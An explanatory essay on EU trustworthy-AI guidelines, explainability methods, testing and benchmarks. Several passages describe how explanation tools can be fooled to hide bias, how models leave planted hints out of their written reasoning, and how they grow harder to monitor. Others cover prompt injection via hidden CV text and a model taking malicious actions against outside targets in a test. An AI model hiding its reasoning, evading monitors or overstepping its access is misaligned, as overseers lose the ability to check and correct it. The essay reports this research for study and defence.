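# Technical and organisational methods for trustworthy AI, and what self-assessment checklists can show

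## What trustworthy AI means and how its methods came to be divided

In European policy, trustworthy AI means AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. The definition comes from guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission and published in April 2019. The group also sorted methods for achieving trustworthy AI into two kinds. Technical methods act on a system, its data or its tests, while organisational methods, which the group called "non-technical", act on people, procedures and institutions. In July 2020 the same group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary questionnaire that organisations can use to check their own systems against the guidelines.

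An organisation that wants to follow the guidelines can therefore choose from many methods. It is harder to know which of them make a system trustworthy, and how anyone outside the organisation could tell.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of relying on a system and expecting it to work as it should. Trustworthiness is whatever would justify that attitude. Either can exist without the other. Suppose that a software company (the provider) sells a system that ranks job applicants, and an employer (the deployer) uses it to choose whom to interview. The recruiters may trust the system because its scores look precise, even though it marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history. Another employer may distrust a sound system after reading about a bad one. A reassuring brochure can increase trust in a system without making it more trustworthy.

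The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence argued in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that people might hold back from using AI unless it was "demonstrably worthy of trust". By this standard, AI must both deserve trust and be shown to deserve it. These are separate requirements, since a provider could have a sound system but no good way of showing that it is sound. The group also named several things that people might trust: the technology, the laws and norms that govern it, and the businesses and public bodies behind it.

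Some readers of the draft objected that trust exists only between people, so nobody can properly trust a machine. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the experts responded by adding a paragraph to the final text, which extends the term to everyone who develops, deploys or uses the system, and to the processes around it. This answers the objection but also gives an assessor more to examine. Whether the ranking system is trustworthy now depends partly on whether recruiters notice a bad ranking and whether the provider repairs faults that customers report, and testing the software alone cannot establish either. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a joint comment on the draft by AlgorithmWatch and members of a Swiss research task force, rejected the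 whole framing.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The European Commission had planned for a group of up to 30 members but appointed 52, whom it announced on 14 June in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). According to slides published by the European Parliament (2019), 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Their task was to write the ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment.

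The group released its draft on 18 December 2018, only six months after its first meeting. The consultation drew more than 500 comments before it closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), and the final text followed on 8 April. Smuha reports that the group met nine times before adoption, and that its rules of procedure called for consensus and allowed any member to write a dissenting opinion. No member wrote one, but the consensus covered the document as a whole, and the first page carries a warning that members did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) among the risks.

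*No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, complained that industry members had succeeded in deleting unalterable ethical principles from the text. Smuha gives a different account, in which the consensus rule kept any stakeholder group from imposing its view, and members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points. But Smuha writes as an insider, and under a consensus rule a group that cannot impose a sentence may still be able to keep one out.

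The guidelines are voluntary, as the Commission had asked, but the experts did not think voluntary measures would always be enough. In the second document, published in June 2019, they gave their advice on legislation. They urged the Commission to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before release compulsory for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

The last chapter of the guidelines contains an assessment list, a set of questions for each requirement. The experts had planned to test it on a few real uses before releasing it, but the timetable did not allow this, and Smuha describes them as sceptical about publishing it by the deadline. After its release, organisations could test the list and comment on it through a survey, interviews or an online forum from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The group turned the results into ALTAI. According to the European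 Commission, the group's mandate ended in July 2020 with the presentation of ALTAI and a companion report on particular sectors.

### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. This means it should comply with all applicable laws and regulations, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone behind it means well. The guidelines treat each component as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might break no law but still treat them in a way that most people would find unfair, or its makers might have good intentions but sell a product that misreads scanned CVs.

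From the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law the group drew four ethical principles:

- respect for human autonomy, so that people keep control over decisions about their own lives
- prevention of harm
- fairness, which includes a way to seek redress
- explicability, meaning that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its results

Because these are still abstract, the group derived seven requirements from them. The table below pairs each requirement with the matters Smuha lists under it and an example from the hiring case.

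| Requirement | What it covers | Example: a system that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | A recruiter can overturn a ranking before any rejection goes out. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fall-back plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | The same CV gets the same score twice, and invisible keywords in the file do not raise it. |
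| Privacy and data governance | Protection of people's privacy, sound and uncorrupted data, control over who can use them | Only the hiring team can open applicants' files. |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Applicants know that software ranks them and can learn which factors counted. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Equally qualified men and women get similar scores. |
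| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | The employer checks whether the system shuts the long-term unemployed out of work. |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress | A named manager answers for errors, and applicants can ask for a fresh decision. |

The requirements can conflict. The employer needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether the system disadvantages that minority, but privacy is a reason not to collect this information. Commenters on the draft asked for guidance on such cases, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Under that section, organisations should not go ahead with a system in its existing form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off.

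### Technical and non-technical methods

A requirement is a goal, and the second chapter of the guidelines also contains the methods for reaching it. Inside Privacy, in *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a lawyers' summary, reproduces the division. There are five technical methods:

- Architectures for Trustworthy AI: developers build rules or limits into the structure of the system, and a separate process can monitor whether it stays within them.
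- Ethics and rule of law by design (X-by-design): designers link each abstract principle to specific decisions about how the system works, as engineers already do with privacy by design.
- Explanation methods: techniques for finding out why a system behaved as it did.
- Testing and validating: checks on the data, on any ready-made model inside the system and on the behaviour of the whole, starting early and continuing after release.
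- Quality of Service Indicators: measures, of security or performance for instance, that give users a baseline idea of how well the developers built and tested the system.

The non-technical list is longer, with eight entries:

- Regulation: existing law, such as product safety and liability rules, and any revision of it.
- Codes of conduct: an organisation writes the aims of trustworthy AI into its own charter or internal rules.
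- Standardisation: agreed standards for design, manufacturing and business practice.
- Certification: a body attests to the public that a system meets such standards.
- Accountability via governance frameworks: for example, a person or board in charge of ethical questions.
- Education and awareness to foster an ethical mind-set: training for developers and users, and information for the people whom a system affects.
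- Stakeholder participation and social dialogue: panels or talks with employees, customers and others who have an interest in the outcome.
- Diversity and inclusive design teams: teams whose members differ in gender, age, culture and profession, as the users do.

In the draft, the experts admitted that some of the technical methods already existed, others needed much improvement and a few did not exist.

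The line between the two lists is not sharp either. An audit is an organisational measure, since people examine other people's work under agreed rules, but an auditor of the ranking system will probably also run tests on it, perhaps by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had already used "audit" in both senses in the draft, where a footnote to "auditable" refers to a technical audit of the algorithm and a procedural audit of how the data were supplied. Documentation is also both technical and organisational. Software produces a log of every score automatically, while the rule that someone must keep the log, read it and act on it is a procedure. Even the draft's passage on testing includes an organisational measure, since it says that as diverse a group of people as possible should carry out the tests.

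The division between technical and organisational methods is still useful because it shows what a measure acts on, but it does not show how good the resulting evidence is. For example, an employer that says it "tested for bias" is reporting that it used a technical method. The statement's value as evidence depends on who ran the test, which applicants it covered, and whether anyone could have published a bad result.

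### From draft to final text

Several of these categories changed between December and April. The draft had two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and included legal compliance in the first. Many commenters thought this conflated law and ethics, and some suspected an attempt to offer ethics in place of regulation. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and lawfulness became a separate component.

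The group cut the five principles to four by dropping beneficence, the duty to do good, which Smuha names among the most disputed points. It also reduced the ten requirements to seven. It merged eight of them into four pairs (robustness with safety, for example, and privacy with data governance), kept transparency and accountability, and added societal and environmental well-being. It dropped the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" after commenters pointed out that the framework ought to cover any system used in Europe, wherever it was made.

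The changes to the methods were smaller but matter more for the question of proof. The draft listed "Traceability & Auditability" as a technical method. The final version places traceability under the transparency requirement and auditability under accountability, so a system must now have both, whatever method its makers use. It also adds quality of service indicators as a technical method. Certification now has its own entry, whereas the draft had touched on it only by mentioning accreditation schemes and product marks under standardisation.

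### Ways of checking, and ways of judging the check

An organisation that has applied such methods may want to show that they worked. In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system answers questions about it, using a tool such as ALTAI. In an outside audit, people from outside the organisation examine the system, but the organisation may pay them, so they are not necessarily independent. In certification, a certifying body formally declares that a system or organisation meets a stated standard, and the declaration covers only what is in that standard.

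Any of these checks can also be judged by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, reach the same result about the same system. Validity is the degree to which the result reflects the property it is meant to measure. Suppose two managers at the software company are separately asked whether the ranking system treats applicants fairly, and both say yes. If the system in fact marks down older applicants, their answers agree but are wrong, so the check is reliable without being valid. A check can hardly be valid without being reliable, because when two assessors give opposite answers about the same system, at least one of them must be mistaken. Poor reliability therefore limits validity.

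People who work on trustworthy AI disagree about where trustworthiness comes from and which checks can show it. Their positions fall roughly into four views. On the engineering view, trustworthiness is a property of the system, which developers can build in and demonstrate through explanation, testing and careful handling of data. On the organisational view, it depends on the people and institutions behind the system, and therefore on their training, codes, standards and lines of responsibility. Supporters of structured self-assessment think the people who know a system best can find its weaknesses and describe it credibly by working through a common list of questions. Critics reply that an organisation's answers about itself prove little, and that only outside checks and binding rules can give the public a reason to believe them.

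## Explaining a system's decisions as a way to make it trustworthy

People who hold the engineering view judge an AI system by its measured properties, much as they would judge a bridge. The provider's good intentions count only as far as they show up in the product. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 63 publications for ways to measure a system against the seven European requirements. They found established metrics for fairness but could offer little more than starting points for the other six, including transparency.

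Explainability is nonetheless one of the main tools of the engineering view. A behavioural test shows how a system treated the cases tested. A correct explanation also shows why, which gives some idea of how the system will treat other cases. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan applicant and the explanation points to the applicant's postcode. The bank now has reason to suspect that the system will reject the applicant's neighbours too, and can investigate before that happens.

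### Three routes to an explanation

The simplest way to make a system's decisions explainable is to use a model that people can read. A scorecard might add 20 points for a steady job and subtract 15 for a missed payment, and a loan officer can follow the whole calculation by hand. People can also follow short decision trees and lists of if-then rules step by step, so none of these models needs a separate explanation.

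Many systems are too complicated for this, as they may combine hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network with millions of numerical weights. Developers then compute an explanation after training, usually by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) describes the common types of explanation ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Feature attribution scores how much each input counted for or against a result. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have led to a different result, such as €200 less debt. Example-based explanations show similar cases from the data.

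LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. LIME adds random noise to one applicant's record to make many slightly altered copies, gets the system's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. They describe the system's behaviour only around that applicant, just as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve.

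Language models offer a third way to explain a system's decisions. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can read these steps. Researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer. They look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step in a calculation, then alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

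### Shapley values and a loan application

SHAP uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In an explanation, the players are the input features and the payoff is the system's score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the system has information only about the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

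$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket contains the change in the score from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding feature $i$, over all orders of revealing the features to the system.

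Take an invented bank whose system uses only income and debt. With no information about an applicant it gives a score of 0.50. With the applicant's income alone the score is 0.70, with the debt alone 0.40, and with both 0.65. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 to 0.70: +0.20 | 0.70 to 0.65: −0.05 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.40 to 0.65: +0.25 | 0.50 to 0.40: −0.10 |
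| Average | +0.225 | −0.075 |

Income contributes +0.225 and debt −0.075. Their sum, +0.15, is the difference between the applicant's score of 0.65 and the baseline of 0.50.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) lists this exact sum as one of three properties of SHAP. The other two are that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit cannot fall when its contribution to the model rises. Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties, which explains much of their appeal to engineers.

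The guarantee has limits. A system with 20 features has more than a million possible sets $S$, so in practice the software works from a sample. Most systems also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of background records. The resulting combination may describe an applicant who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. The applicant also cannot work out from the figure of +0.225 how much more income would be enough for a loan, and nobody can tell from it whether income ought to count so heavily.

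### Testing whether explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the result. Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye because people tend to accept an explanation that matches what they would have looked at themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the appearance of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, can be misleading. A faithful map should change if the classifier loses what it has learned, and the paper tested this in two ways. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. That network did no better than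 chance on new images, so its maps should have looked different from those of a properly trained network.

Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection to the classifier. Two other methods gave mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, a person could still make out the bird in these methods' maps, but the positive and negative values no longer correlated with those in the original maps.

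These tests can rule a method out, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. They also don't account for deliberate deception. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a provider that wants to sell a biased system and knows that customers or regulators will check it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods query the system with artificial records, which look different from real ones. The researchers therefore trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a system that applied the biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to artificial records.

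They tried this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the defendants, the biased rule predicted reoffending from race alone, and for the loan applicants it used only gender. LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in the disguised systems. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Florida data and got nearly identical results. They also confirmed that the deception depends on how accurate the detector is. LIME failed abruptly once the detector was fairly accurate, while SHAP began to fail at a lower detector accuracy but more gradually.

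The trick takes deliberate fraud, so it doesn't suggest that most explanations of this kind are false. But it matters a great deal when a provider offers an explanation as proof to outsiders. A simple remedy is to check the system's decisions directly. The disguised system still discriminated whenever it scored a real person, so anyone who compared its decisions on actual defendants by race would have found the bias.

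### Reasoning that language models write down

A chain of thought looks like a better explanation than a row of numbers because it sets out steps in sentences. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions that it would have to meet. Suppose a bank uses a language model to recommend whether to grant loans, and one applicant's file contains a note that another bank has refused them a loan. The written reasoning is sufficient if it determines the recommendation. It is complete if it covers everything in the file that affected the recommendation, including the note. It is necessary if the model uses it, so that changing the reasoning would change the recommendation.

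Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer and never mentions the hint, its reasoning has left out the cause. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which language models often did this. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), adds that models often wrote a spurious derivation of the planted answer. It also describes cases in which a model made a mistake in its written steps but corrected it internally, so it gave the right answer even though the written steps were wrong.

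Researchers usually test whether a model needs its written reasoning by interfering with it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to do this: asking for the answer before any reasoning, inserting an error into the steps, or replacing the steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the text. Results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it. On an easier task, a model may keep producing steps long after its answer is fixed.

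Much of the recent work examines the more modest question of whether an overseer can use the text to catch misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as the degree to which one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a system's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by several prominent AI researchers, recommends that developers invest in the method but warns that it may be fragile.

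Evidence from late 2026 supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that weaken this kind of oversight: solving problems without written steps, and controlling what those steps contain. Models that predict text better, as newer ones generally do, can do more without written steps. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control over what the steps contain. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

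AISI reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a recent model solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when the testers told them to. How often they do this without being told to is unknown, so the tests show what models can do rather than how they usually behave. OpenAI's documentation for its model Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, does record that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

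Internal activity might fill the gap, since the silent corrections show that researchers can sometimes find things there that the text omits. But it is not yet a dependable substitute. AISI describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup for when written reasoning stops being useful.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

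A faithful explanation still has to reach someone who can act on it. The bank relies on its loan officer to notice a bad reason and overrule the system. Researchers have studied this kind of decision in many experiments, in which people judge cases using an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation.

Haag pooled the results of 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations, but most of that gain came from the advice. Compared with people who had the same kind of advice without explanations, the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations, across 7,706 participants. This means an average participant with explanations would do better than about 54% of those without them, where 50% would mean no difference. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias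 and 0.05 in the soundest ones, which is not significantly different from zero. The three types of explanation (attributions, counterfactuals and examples) did not differ significantly from one another.

Explanations can help in some cases and do harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the effect depends on whether people can learn from experience. They re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When participants got explanations but never found out the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they also saw the correct answer after each case, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although this estimate is uncertain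 enough that the true difference could be zero.

The finding is suggestive at best, since only 10 of the 74 studies gave any such feedback and none varied it experimentally. If it holds, it is a problem for many of the uses that worry regulators. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, often years later, but never whether those it turned down would have repaid. Recruiters likewise never learn how the applicants they reject would have performed.

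The usefulness of an explanation also depends on what it adds to a person's own knowledge. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) revisited two earlier experiments. In one, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, which people find difficult, and all the explanations reliably improved their decisions. In the other, participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped because they contained little beyond what readers could already see.

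Explanations can also make people less careful. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, 200 people sorted items into price classes with AI advice. Explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the advice, but they also increased participants' trust in the system's competence and led them to place more of the responsibility on it. Both effects made overreliance more common.

A different design may avoid some of this. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional explanations with "evaluative AI" as support for people who report illegal online content. Evaluative AI sets out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one recommendation. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and coped better with the AI's mistakes. However, their accuracy still suffered most when the AI was almost right, and they still removed too much when its advice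 was too sweeping.

### Imperfect explanations or readable models

Defenders of explanation methods can accept most of these results and still argue that an explanation need not be perfect to expose a fault. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature when nobody had disguised the biased system, and most biased systems result from carelessness rather than fraud. A developer who sees "race" or "postcode" at the top of the list has learned something useful, even if the exact figures are off. Similarly, a chain of thought that openly describes a plan to cheat is good evidence of the plan, even though other plans may go unmentioned. The methods can also improve. Chauhan and colleagues multiplied the LIME and SHAP scores and found the combination harder to fool than either method alone, though they did not try an attack designed for the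 combination.

I find no flaw in this reply as far as debugging goes.

 

The reply is weaker when a provider offers explanations as proof to outsiders. A bad reason on the list is evidence of a fault, but a list with no bad reasons is only weak evidence that the system has no faults, because the method may have missed one or the provider may have hidden it. An organisation that answers ALTAI's questions on explainability by pointing to its SHAP charts has shown that it looked for problems, but outsiders still cannot tell how well it looked.

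The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that organisations making decisions about bail, parole or credit should use a readable model wherever one performs as well as a black box. If a computed explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be a simpler version of that model, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise the explanation is wrong about some people and nobody can be sure which ones, which she thinks is unacceptable for such decisions.

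Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Her best-known example uses the Florida data on defendants. A list of three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of previous offences, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. Anyone can read the rules and object that a young man should not count as a higher risk because of his sex. Readable rules can still be unfair, but people can argue about the rules themselves instead of an approximation of them.

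Rudin's case is strongest for systems like the bank's, which work from a few dozen known facts about each person. It is much weaker for systems that process images or free text, where no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a large neural network. There is also little evidence that people catch more errors when they work with a readable model. Most of the experiments Haag pooled used explanations computed after the fact, so their disappointing results are evidence against those methods and leave Rudin's alternative largely untested.

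## Testing systems and governing their data

A bank can check its loan system without explaining any of the system's decisions, by running it on past applications from people whose repayment records the bank knows and counting the errors. The engineering view relies on such tests and on data governance, which is control over the source and quality of a system's data and over who can use them. Testing also depends on data governance, because bad test data can hide a bad system.

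### Accuracy on new cases, and for whom

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the finished system only on that part, because a model can memorise its training data, as networks did when Adebayo and colleagues trained them on shuffled labels. Measuring accuracy on held-out data helps meet the requirement of technical robustness and safety.

A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 95% of a bank's borrowers repay, a system that approves everybody is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the borrowers who will default. Testers therefore count two kinds of error separately: rejecting borrowers who would repay and approving borrowers who would default. The records set aside for testing also exclude everyone the bank turned down, so the test gives little information about such applicants.

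An average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out applicants are under 60 and 100 are 60 or over. If the system is right about 95% of the younger group and 60% of the older one, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%. Reporting results separately for each group helps meet the fairness requirement. McCormack and Bendechache note that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (those under its strictest rules short of a ban) to document accuracy for specific persons or groups.

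Testers must decide what equal treatment means. Suppose that 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 60, so both groups would have an error rate of zero but different approval rates. To equalise approvals, the bank would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who would not. The impact ratio that hiring auditors use compares selection rates, while other fairness measures compare errors. A provider free to choose the measure can therefore often find one on which its system looks fair.

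### Changed inputs, attacks and red-teaming

A robustness test changes an input in a way that should not affect the output and checks whether it does. Someone testing a system that ranks job applicants might convert a CV to another file format, reorder its sections or change British spelling to American. If the applicant's ranking changes, the system has a fault, which the tester can detect without knowing the correct ranking.

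Other changes are hostile. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model give help it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes, such as white text in a CV with an instruction to rank the applicant first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's new model withstood 99.79% of such injections in automated tests, up from 96.23%. That is a large improvement, but at a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, OpenAI therefore also reports results from a stricter test, in which an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts and adapts them to the model's replies. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

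The choice of attacks affects the result too. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models that had practised on earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse on it. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a held-out attacker, one that had supplied no training data.

In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a system fail by any means they can think of, to find faults that nobody had listed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the organisation tested the OpenAI model for biological misuse, using variants with different safeguards. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every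 one. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection, which OpenAI fixed before release.

Red-teaming is much worse at measuring how common a fault is than at finding it. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra went on to take malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Changing the wording of the instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Neither figure is the model's failure rate in ordinary use, because testers built the scenario to provoke this behaviour. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests on difficult prompts.

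### What a clean record can show

Sometimes a test turns up no failures at all. Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ each time somebody uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that $n$ tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

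If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. For an employer with 20,000 applicants a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 200 wrong decisions. One failure among the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

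The rule assumes that the tests are independent and represent the cases the system will handle. Test sets often violate both assumptions, which quickly raises the limit.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3,000 independent, representative CVs | 0.1% |
| 300 independent, representative CVs | 1% |
| 300 CVs, really 30 CVs in ten versions each that pass or fail together | about 10% |
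| The 15 applicants over 60 among the 300, for their age group | about 18% |

No formula corrects for an unrepresentative sample. If all 300 CVs came from recent graduates, the result has little bearing on how well the system handles a 55-year-old welder's CV. The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure and nobody changes the system afterwards. It doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

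In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on internal coding work, an automated monitor flagged no misbehaviour at the highest severity level across 54,218 simulated tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate should be below about 1 in 18,000 if the tasks were representative and the monitor missed nothing. But the sample contained only tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct, and the company cautions that internal use differs from outside use. In a note added to the system card six days after publication, OpenAI concedes that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

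Outsiders need at least the number of tests to do this arithmetic. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the same system card omits this number for OpenAI's internal test for hallucinations (confident false statements).

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure

Providers of language models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A large sample of tasks is no help if the tasks measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark creators had checked whether their tasks measured the right thing. They searched 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

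Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators said it did, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often used contested definitions of terms such as "harmlessness".

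The sampling was also weak. The creators took all their tasks from easily obtained datasets in 12.3% of cases, and some of their tasks in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam is a poor guide to its arithmetic with larger numbers. Tests can also be contaminated, which means that the questions or close variants of them have got into the training data, so the test no longer measures how a model handles unseen questions. Language models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because of contamination.

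The review itself relied on a questionnaire, and its reliability was moderate. Two experts independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would make a figure like 16.0% reassuring. The sample also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a parallel review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which listed nine systemic problems, including misaligned incentives and gaming.

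Bean and colleagues studied what creators had written about their benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead studied test results, ranking 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, a model that ranks high on one should usually rank high on the other, and the two rankings should agree more closely with each other than with the ranking from a benchmark that measures something else.

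Safety benchmarks often failed the first part of this check because rankings on benchmarks for the same concept agreed only weakly. Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning had the opposite problem, because their rankings agreed about as well across concepts as within them. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

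Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. A provider could therefore report steady progress against bias when its models had mainly become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the documentation of recent commercial models.

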